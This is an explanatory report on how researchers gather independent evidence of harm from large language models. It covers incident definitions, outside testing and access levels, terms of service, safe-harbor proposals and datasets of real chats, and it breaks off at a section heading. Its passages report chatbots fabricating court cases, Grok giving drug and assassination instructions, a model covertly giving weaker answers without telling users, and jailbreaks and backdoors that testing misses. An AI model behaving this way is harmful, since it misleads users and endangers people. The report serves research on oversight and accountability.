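# Independent evidence on the harms of large language models: why it is hard to assemble and what early studies have found

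## What counts as independent evidence that a language model did harm

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. More than a billion people use products built on LLMs, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is hard for outsiders to find out whether, and how often, these products harm people, because the developers hold most of the relevant material, including the conversations, the exact versions of each model and their own measurements. Evidence is independent if the developer does not control the research question, the method or the publication of the results. Researchers have begun to gather such evidence on unequal treatment, false answers, mental health, learning and work, and deliberate misuse.

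### The model and the product around it

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict text. Given some words, it estimates how likely each possible continuation is. A chatbot writes its reply by repeating that prediction, adding a word or part of a word each time. Likely text is often true, but not always. Developers therefore train the model further, on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it answers questions and declines some requests.

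The product people use includes more than this model. The company usually begins every conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user does not see. Filters, which are separate programs, block certain requests and replies. A memory feature may add notes from earlier conversations. The company can change any of these layers, or the model itself, without changing the product's name. Software firms that connect through an API, a paid connection for sending text to a model and receiving its reply, may get the model without some of these layers.

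A finding about one configuration of a model may not hold for the next, so anyone quoting an error rate has to say which configuration they mean. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the small on-device model that Apple makes available to outside app developers. Apple's published benchmark results are for a different, specialised version that those developers cannot use. The model confidently invented answers to 69% of 110 questions that rested on a false premise. Another experiment kept the same model but added a wrapper that asked each question several times and withheld the answer if the replies disagreed. Confident inventions fell from 75% to 3%, but the wrapper required more computation and gave fewer answers.

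### Harm, risk, hazard and incident

Harm is a loss or injury that has already happened to a person or group. Risk combines the probability of a future loss with its severity. The most widely discussed definitions of AI-related events come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

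Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a painkiller. If only a tester sees the reply, the event is a hazard. It is still a hazard if a user plans to take the dose but a pharmacist stops them, since Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. It becomes an incident when somebody takes the dose and falls ill. Psychological injury also counts as harm to health, which is especially relevant to chatbots.

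The OECD definition of an incident is broad in two ways. It sets no standard of proof for showing that the system "led to" the harm, so a database can list an event whose cause is still in dispute. It also includes misinformation and hate speech among the intangible harms that may breach fundamental rights. On that reading, a false statement can be an incident before anyone can identify a person it harmed. Both choices are reasonable for monitoring, where including too many events is better than missing some, but they make incident counts a poor measure of how many people a model has injured.

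### From output to injury

A stricter way to read the evidence is to ask which of five links it establishes.

- **Output:** the model produces something false, biased, abusive or dangerous.
- **Exposure:** a real person, outside any test, receives it.
- **Response:** that person believes it or acts on it.
- **Injury:** someone ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- **Frequency:** all of this happens at some known rate.

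An LLM's output can harm someone who never reads it. For example, a job applicant may never see the LLM's summary of their application that a recruiter reads.

Some simple arithmetic shows why no link can stand in for the others. Let N be the number of real conversations, o the share that contain the bad output, r the share of those in which the user acts on it, and i the share of those in which the act leaves someone worse off. Then

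injuries = N × o × r × i

With invented values of 1 in 1,000 for o, 1 in 10 for r and 1 in 100 for i, a billion conversations would lead to 1,000 injuries. Laboratory tests mostly estimate o. If r and i could each be ten times higher or lower, the number of injuries could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000, even if o were measured precisely.

A model's error rate also affects how often people act on its errors. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a catalogue by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, argues that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. As a made-up example, if users act on 1% of the worse model's errors and 90% of the better model's, they act on a false answer in 0.5% of conversations with the worse model and 0.9% with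 the better one. A falling error rate is therefore weak evidence of falling harm unless someone has also observed what users do.

Researchers often use the word "harm" for events well before the fourth link. Pandey and colleagues call a confident error "the harmful event", but such an error is an output. They partly addressed the user's response by testing whether anything visible in a reply could warn a reader that it was wrong. A statistical classifier using 15 such features scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5. This is good reason to expect people to miss the errors, but it remains an inference because the classifier analysed texts, not readers' behaviour.

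### One case through all five links

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Judge Kevin Castel's decision sanctioning Schwartz, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), records what followed in unusual detail.

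ChatGPT indisputably fabricated court decisions. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, included named judges and a docket number. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that no such ruling existed.

The evidence for exposure and response is testimony. Schwartz searched for the full text of *Varghese*, failed to find it and cited it anyway. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told the court. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document without reading any of the cases and filed it on March 1, 2023. Few studies of chatbots have evidence as good as a user explaining under questioning what he believed. But Schwartz was facing punishment when he testified, and Castel found another of his statements not credible.

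Injury is the difficult part of this case. Some losses are clear, since Avianca's lawyers spent time and money exposing the fake cases, the court lost time too, and real judges had their names attached to opinions they never wrote. Mata's lawyers and their firm also had to pay $5,000, as the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported, but Castel based the sanctions on bad faith and wrote that the record "now would look quite different" if they had confessed promptly. Castel says only that Mata himself "may be deprived" of arguments based on genuine precedents. The court did dismiss Mata's suit, according to the legal news site Above the Law, but Avianca had raised the time limit in January, weeks before the fake cases reached the court, and an honest brief might have failed as well. To say that ChatGPT made Mata lose, one would have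 to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it, and nobody does.

A single lawsuit doesn't show how often a harm occurs, and counting lawsuits doesn't solve the problem. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It held 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, according to a vendor's blog, Vaquill AI (2026). Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with an LLM, so the count can't be converted into a rate. The count would grow if models invented more cases, if more people used them, or if judges checked more often. It also depends on which cases are included. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations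 Tracker*, counts suspected cases together with confirmed ones.

### Where evidence comes from

Tests of a model, in which researchers send it prompts and score the replies, cost the least and show what the model produces. Conversation records show what real users asked and received, and sometimes how they reacted. Company statistics can cover the whole user base, so they are best suited to measuring how often harm occurs, but outsiders can seldom check them, and companies have become less open, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Incident reports and lawsuits start with someone who says they were injured and work back to the cause. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which *Name it to tame it* describes, draws on public sources, so it misses incidents that were never made public. Clinical records contain a doctor's account of an injury, usually without the chat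 that may have preceded it. Trials that randomly assign people to use the model or not are the best way to isolate its effect, though ethics rules keep researchers from provoking serious injuries. Economic data such as payrolls and job advertisements show changes across whole occupations, but LLMs are only one of many possible causes.

### Four tests of independence

Any of these sources can be more or less independent of the developer, depending on who pays for the study, who grants access to the model or the data, who chooses the question, and who can stop publication. The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts differ.

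| Arrangement | Who pays | Who grants access | Who chooses the question | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University audit through a public API | University or outside funder | Developer, on the terms any customer gets | Researchers | Researchers alone |
| Study written jointly with a company | Often both sides | Developer, including private data | Both, by negotiation | Often the developer, through a right of review |
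| Invited evaluator | Developer or the evaluator's own funders | Developer, by private agreement | Both, within an agreed scope | Depends on the contract |
| Company report | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

The last column matters most. If ten of twenty sound studies find harm and a company can withhold eight of those ten, readers see twelve studies, two of which find harm. They would put the share at a sixth instead of a half, even though every published sentence is correct. Money and access tend to affect the evidence less directly. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and even the university auditor depends on a connection that the company can cut off.

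Researchers at Google and the University of Washington wrote the paper *Stochastic Parrots*. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper, and a conference accepted it nine days later. Google has said that she resigned. The paper still came out in March 2021, but it might not have if everyone who wrote it had worked at Google.

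Independence removes one reason to doubt evidence, which is that the party with the most to lose decided what the public would learn. It does not guarantee accuracy, since a university team may write bad prompts, and a company's analysis of its own logs may still be right.

### The first catalogues were forecasts

Much of the vocabulary for LLM harms goes back to two publications from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. They contain mostly predictions, though people often cite them as evidence that the harms are real.

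UW News, the University of Washington's news service, described *Stochastic Parrots* as a review of the literature on risks, and the paper's chapter on harms relies on reasoning. Because training text contains stereotypes, Bender and colleagues "foresee" that models will reproduce and amplify them, and that readers may then suffer or discriminate. Other researchers had shown that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and the paper considers how extremist recruiters could use such text. It also describes one person who was harmed, a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. This case includes output, exposure, response and injury, but the software was a translation system, and a single arrest doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

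Weidinger and colleagues were more systematic, marking each of their 21 risks as "observed" (eleven) or "anticipated" (ten). The anticipated risks include all four malicious uses, over-reliance on human-like chatbots, and damage to the quality of jobs.

A risk can be labelled "observed" without evidence that anyone was harmed. The label covers the risk of causing material harm through bad medical or legal information, based on a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should". The risk of leading users into unethical or illegal acts has the same label because GPT-3 did little better than chance at matching virtues to descriptions of behaviour, although no user had committed such an act. The evidence for the privacy entry is stronger, because the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda disclosed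 names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and a class-action lawsuit followed.

This is not a fault in the catalogues, because few members of the public had used an LLM when DeepMind's researchers finished theirs in the summer of 2021, and there was little injury to measure. They offered the list as a way to anticipate harms. Whether a bad answer leads to a bad outcome depends partly on how people interact with powerful conversational systems, and they described the existing research on this as "sparse".

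## Testing a model from outside the company

A university team that tests a model through a public API can publish what it likes, but the company still runs the computers, writes the terms of service and can close the account. This control affects what an outside test can show.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to know how often a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. The type of account the team opens determines what it can test. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, forbid customers to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". The API comes under separate business terms, so the team can use a program to send it thousands of questions. To test the app, the team has to type the questions by hand, starting a new chat each time with the memory feature off. Since the API may lack some of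 the app's safeguards, a careful team would test both. If 4% of 5,000 API replies are dangerous but only 1% of a few hundred app replies are, the higher rate applies to software that other firms build on the model, not to the safer app that most people use.

Next the team writes its questions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that results depend on how testers try to draw out a behaviour. Real users may leave out their weight, misremember what the packet says or mention another medicine halfway through. Deliberately difficult questions are good for finding errors, but to estimate what share of real conversations contain one, the team would need records of what people actually ask.

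The same question can get different replies, because the program usually picks each next word partly at random. One reply per question is therefore a poor guide. If a share p of replies is dangerous, an estimate from n independent replies has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a tester finds 30 dangerous replies in 1,000, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point either way. If the tester finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (three divided by the number of replies), which would mean 30,000 dangerous replies over ten million similar conversations. Both calculations assume that the replies are independent, so a tester learns much less about the model from a hundred replies to each of ten questions than from one reply to each of a thousand.

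Scoring a model's replies takes far more work than collecting them. Five hundred questions, asked 20 times each of four models, produce 40,000 replies. At an assumed price of one cent each, the replies would cost $400, but a person spending a minute on each would need 667 hours to score them. Many teams therefore use another LLM as the scorer, but false alarms can distort the results when the behavior they are looking for is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are dangerous, and the scorer catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 110 replies in total, and a team that relied on that count would report a rate eleven times too high. People need to read at least the flagged replies, plus a sample of the others to check for dangerous replies the scorer missed.

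It can also be hard to tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer, or the app cut off the reply, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) Sometimes a model's answers are restricted without a visible refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. After protests, the company apologised and made the restriction visible. It said that flagged requests would openly go to an older model and that the API would return a reason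 for each refusal, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. But a team testing Fable 5 on AI development in its first days could have mistaken the effects of the safeguard for the limits of the model.

Finally, the team publishes its results, though researchers sometimes withhold part of them. Longpre and his co-authors report, from informal discussions with colleagues, that some researchers were unsure whether to release prompts that had defeated a model's safeguards, and sometimes shared them only with close contacts. Without the prompts, other teams can't repeat the test. But once the prompts are public, attackers can copy them, and the developer can block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying fault.

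### What each level of access can show

An LLM's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and examine its internal workings. Several kinds of access offer more than a chat window but less than the weights.

| Access | What the tester can do | What a result can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Type questions into the app | What one account received, with every layer of the product in place | How often it happens, because samples are small |
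| API | Send thousands of prompts and choose some settings | How often the model gives a bad reply to a given set of prompts | Whether the app would have replied differently |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | The rate of short answers too rare for sampling to catch | The rate of harmful content in long replies |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether an ability remains underneath the refusals | Whether an ordinary user would ever meet it |
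| Weights | Read and alter the model's internal states | Signs of hidden behaviour that no test prompt triggered | What the finished product does |
| Internal documents | Read about training data, filters and the company's own tests | Whether public claims match internal results | Anything the company didn't record |

Output probabilities are useful because they replace some of the sampling. If a model answers "yes" 1% of the time when someone asks whether twelve tablets at once are safe, there is a 37% chance that the answer never appears in a hundred samples, but the probabilities would reveal it in a single query. The method works less well for long replies because dangerous advice can take many forms.

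Charnock and colleagues sort access into black-box (prompts and replies only), grey-box (some internal signals, such as probabilities, and some fine-tuning) and white-box (everything inside the model). They wrote their taxonomy for tests of dangerous capabilities before release, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. They match the three levels to three standards in the Code, with black-box access as current best practice, and add two dimensions, information and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

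By this classification, most university research on harm has no special access. Even black-box access can include things that ordinary customers don't get, such as the model's raw reasoning, a version not trained to refuse, or a way to turn off the filters. The case for deeper access rests partly on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) by Stephen Casper and others. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite it for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off only by a particular trigger. There are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

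Limited access is a strong reason to doubt claims that a model is safe, but a much weaker reason to doubt evidence of harm. A single transcript can prove that a model did something, but no number of transcripts can prove that it never will. Deeper access may even distract from the question of harm. Charnock and colleagues reasonably complain that filters on the released product hide what the model can do, but in a study of what happens to users, those filters are part of what the researchers want to measure.

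### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so researchers can run a fixed copy on their own machines. Nobody can suspend their account or change the model halfway through the study. Researchers can also read the model's internal states, train it further and give the same copy to another team to check. According to Longpre and colleagues, outside testing in early 2024 focused mainly on Meta's Llama 2, partly because of these advantages, and on OpenAI's models, because so many people used them.

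Testing an open model doesn't show how a closed one behaves, because the two were trained differently and the researchers' copy lacks the other layers of a commercial chatbot. An experiment on an open model can show that a type of fault exists and how it arises, but researchers still have to look for the fault in ChatGPT or Gemini before claiming that users of those chatbots face it. Open models also come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

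Researchers also need computers powerful enough to run the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. Researchers who pay to use a model through an API don't need the hardware, but providers charge in dollars, and people working in less widely supported languages pay more for the same amount of useful text.

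### Terms of service, bans and invitations

Much research on harms appears to break no company rules. Researchers can, for example, ask a model medical questions through an API, or compare its replies to two job applications that differ only in the name. Conflicts with the rules arise when a test requires the researcher to behave like a vulnerable or malicious user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits "soliciting methods" of suicide or self-harm, which a researcher posing as a suicidal teenager would have to do. It also forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization". The version with these rules took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes in company terms. OpenAI requires accurate information at registration, so an adult who registered as a 15-year-old to see what replies teenagers receive would seem to be in breach.

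Other rules restrict research by accident. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. Three of the companies restricted passing a chatbot off as human, which psychologists may need to do to compare how people react to chatbots and to humans. OpenAI required its approval for national security uses, but the team found no link for requesting it. They suggest that companies add a standard "Research Use" clause permitting genuine research with ethical oversight. They based their findings on the documents alone and didn't interview researchers about how often the rules had stopped a study.

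Nobody seems to know how many researchers have had their accounts suspended. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). These figures cover all users, and the number of researchers among them could be a handful or several thousand. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. In the case they do describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The paper also acknowledges that its sources had all chosen to do safety research, so it misses people whom the rules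 had frightened off. The evidence shows that suspensions happen and that researchers worry about them, but it can't show how much research has been lost.

Companies sometimes offer researchers help instead. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants usually receive $1,000 in API credits for work on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. That would have covered the 40,000 replies in the example above. Anthropic doesn't explain rejections, and participants must still follow the Usage Policy. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can seek an exemption through that employee, who may start an internal approval process. Other people can still buy credits and test whatever they like within the rules, but the company helps choose which questions are cheap to study, and people it already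 knows can more easily get permission for the most sensitive tests.

Studies that depend on a company's goodwill are also harder to repeat. Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator is independent only if it can choose its methods, publish freely, repeat its tests and continue its work over time. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, groups that designed a test without controlling the computing, funding or model access behind it were at most partly independent. Governments face the same problem. In a 2025 joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tests on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

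### Safe harbor, from proposal to practice

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere) in early 2024 and found that none fully met their standard for one, though four met it in part. Most of these promises covered conventional security research, such as breaking into accounts, but not research on biased or harmful replies. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

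The paper proposes that companies make a legal commitment and a technical one to outside researchers. Under the legal commitment, companies would promise not to sue researchers who obey the law and follow strict rules on reporting flaws and protecting privacy, and the company would not be the sole judge of their good faith. Under the technical commitment, companies would not suspend those researchers' accounts. They could let universities and other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, who would work through traceable API keys, or they could run an open appeals process with independent review. The technical commitment is needed because losing an account can stop a researcher's work even if the company has promised not to sue. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

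By late 2026 companies had adopted some legal protections for outside researchers. In January, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting software flaws, launched a standard commitment for organisations to adopt (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Organisations that adopt its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to waive terms of service that would interfere with it. The statement protects only research on those organisations' systems, and only if the researcher reports the findings to them.

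Flaw-reporting schemes have broadened too, but they suit some harms better than others. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes general breaches of content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety. Outside its listed categories, OpenAI may reward reports of flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A prompt that reliably extracts private data might qualify, but a finding that a model gives slightly worse medical advice to women, spread over 20,000 replies, has no discrete remedy and may not be noticeable in any single reply. Anthropic runs a bounty for jailbreaks, and programs that adjust its safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Researchers who study self-harm or discrimination would still need individual permission for anything that the Usage Policy forbids, though outsiders may have the most to add on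 those subjects. Charnock and colleagues cite *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, for the point that outside reviewers bring a wider range of expertise and methods.

### The copyright exemption

Some researchers feared that the law restricted their work. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress may grant exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, including biased and harmful outputs. The Justice Department also called for specific protections for such research. The Librarian refused the exemption on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office.

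The reasons in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) are more favourable to researchers than the result. Perlmutter concluded that the petitioners had not shown that their methods bypassed any lock the law protects. For instance, someone who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* interprets the decision as also clearing jailbreak prompts and the evasion of rate limits, provided the researcher does nothing else illegal. Other statutes still apply, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

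Perlmutter found that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, and noted that the petitioners had cited Longpre and colleagues, who say that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions. An exemption from section 1201 would not have restored a suspended account. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids opening a new account after a ban, so a researcher who does so may lose that account too, even if they are safe from a section 1201 claim. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round of exemptions in June.

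### The companies' objections

The most serious objection to the safe harbor is that criminals could misuse it. A researcher testing whether a model will help write malware sends the same messages as a criminal who wants malware, and if a company relaxed its rules for anyone who claimed to be a researcher, many people would soon make that claim falsely. The legal half of the safe harbor largely avoids this problem, because protection depends on what people did, and a criminal could not later show that they had followed the rules on disclosure. The technical half is harder, because somebody has to decide whose account stays open before all the facts are known. Vetting by universities would help, though a vetted person could still misbehave or have their key stolen. Anthropic's programs for cybersecurity and biology show that a company can vet users and adjust its safeguards for them, even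 in fields where mistakes could cause serious harm. It is hard to see why similar vetting would be too dangerous for studies of discrimination or eating disorders.

Vetting applicants takes staff time, and Anthropic says it sometimes gets thousands of applications a week for research credits. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard procedures and a dedicated contact person. They also argue that the benefits of outside evaluation may outweigh the burden, since companies often commission it voluntarily. But this shows only that companies gain from the evaluations they choose. A critical study that the company didn't ask for may greatly benefit the public without benefiting the developer at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that safe harbors cover both lawsuits and suspensions, and notes that developers could promise this by contract without waiting for legislation.

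Companies also worry that testers will expose their safeguards. Anthropic defended its hidden restrictions on Fable 5 partly by arguing that visible ones take longer to get right because people can probe them. Requiring researchers to report a flaw and wait before publishing it gives the company time to fix it, but this protects the public only if the wait has a time limit.

Testing through an ordinary account poses little risk to a company's trade secrets, but deeper access poses much more. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues answer that testers can work at the company's offices or through a special API that keeps the weights on the company's servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad academic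 agreement that secure systems can make deeper access possible, but finds that companies have put little of this into practice.

Privacy justifies care with training data and records of real conversations, but it is a poor reason to prevent tests in which researchers write all the prompts themselves. The exception is tests that try to make the model reveal personal information from its training data, and rules on handling that information could address those.

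The security measures also create a problem, because they give some control back to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for evaluators to work inside companies, suggests company-managed devices, background checks and activity logs, but warns that overly strict terms could keep evaluators from following up unexpected findings. A confidentiality agreement can also give the company a say over what evaluators publish. Evaluators who want to see inside a model therefore need the right to publish written into their contract before they start, with a narrow exception for real secrets and a deadline for the company to raise objections.

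## Getting hold of real conversations

Whoever tests a model writes the questions, so even unlimited access to the model can't reveal what people ask it or what it tells them. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 10% of questions about mixing medicines and to 0.1% of everything else. If one conversation in 100 is about mixing medicines, about 0.2% of all conversations go wrong, and half of those concern medicines. If it is one in 10,000, the total is about 0.1% and medicines hardly matter. In general, the share of conversations with a bad reply is

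o = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

where each w is a subject's share of all conversations and each e is the rate of bad replies on that subject. Tests measure e. To learn w, researchers need usage data, meaning records of what real users and a model said to each other, or statistics drawn from them.

### Why chats are harder to study than posts

Many social media posts are public, so a researcher can collect them without the company's help, count how many people shared a false claim and read the replies. Usually only the user sees a chat, so if a chatbot tells someone to stop taking their medication, no stranger can correct or report the reply. The Washington Post wrote in November 2025 that there is "little way for those outside the company to know" how people use ChatGPT, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*.

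Chats are also long and personal. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, studied the complete chat histories of 300 regular users. Conversations averaged six exchanges and lasted an average of 16.6 hours from first message to last, though a few very long ones raise the average duration. By mid-2025, most participants had told ChatGPT something personal about themselves.

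### Free chatbots that keep a record

Researchers can obtain chats by offering a free chatbot to people who agree to have their conversations published. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two such chatbots, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm in a second window that the team could publish their data. The public dataset has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected another million conversations between April and August 2023, on a website where visitors could try and compare 25 models. They consented by accepting the terms of use.

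WildChat's 2.6 million exchanges would amount to about a minute and a half of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, when users sent some 29,000 messages a second, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A bigger weakness than its size is that people who find a free chatbot on a site for programmers are not a random sample of users. A random sample a hundredth as large would be enough for most purposes. Zhao and his co-authors expected many users to work in IT or to come from the Reddit forums where people had shared the link, and they thought anonymity might attract people with something to hide. About a quarter of the IP addresses were in Russia or China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT.

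Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers. Nearly half of the conversations were with one version of Vicuna, an open-weight model that was the site's default, and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the chats as evaluation sessions, in which people test the models and enter adversarial and explicit prompts early on. OpenAI's content filter flagged 863 of the million conversations for self-harm. People in real distress may well avoid a website if they are told it will publish what they write.

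Both datasets are open to anyone, so other teams can check published results, but they are ageing. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) still relied on WildChat's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but traffic spikes so sharply in its later months that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only the data from before September 2024. The larger version also offers little evidence of how a person's use changes over time, because nearly 95% of its users appear in only one conversation, according to Karnam and colleagues.

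### Donated histories

In data donation, users download their own chat records and give them to researchers. As *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains, Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. ChatGPT's export function also works for Americans. Users request the file from OpenAI and upload it to the research team's website. The file records when each message was sent and which model version replied. Donation is one of the most independent sources of real chats because the company chooses neither the participants nor the research question.

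The projects are small but growing. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed full exports from 36 undergraduates at one American university, who received $10 each. Karnam and colleagues obtained 138,231 conversations from their 300 donors, paying $5 for each history. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) started with 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, and analysed the histories of 1,057 of the donors. Researchers can also get histories through a commercial data provider, as *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) did for ChatGPT and Gemini.

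A full history can show part of how users respond to a chatbot. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the study period. Taking up a suggestion here means letting the chatbot steer the conversation. The records don't show what anyone did after closing the app.

Many donation projects leave out light users because they require a minimum amount of use. Karnam and colleagues asked for at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which required 50 conversations, warns that donors could have removed some conversations before uploading them. Only four of Karnam and colleagues' donors were 65 or older, and studies that recruit through paid survey sites rarely reach children. People who have died or are seriously ill can't donate unless a relative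 does it for them.

Some projects seek out harmful conversations. SPIRALS, a project of Stanford and three other American universities, asks visitors whether they have "had a harmful experience with a chatbot" and invites them to send transcripts. This is a sensible way to study how conversations go wrong, and it has already produced research on delusional users, but it can't show how often this happens.

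### Links that users made public

Most chatbots let users create a web link to a conversation, and the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, has kept many of these links. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the archive to collect 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Unlike those in WildChat, these conversations come from the products people normally use, retain features such as web citations, and involve users who did not know that researchers would read them. But 72% are from ChatGPT and only 946 are from Claude. People also choose what to share, and Yan and colleagues think users favour chats they consider appropriate or valuable.

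Public links to conversations have exposed serious failures. Fortune (2025) found transcripts through Google, including one in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user how to make an illegal drug and another in which it gave detailed instructions for assassinating Musk. Grok gave both replies in actual conversations, though the users may have been testing it.

### Panels, surveys and diaries

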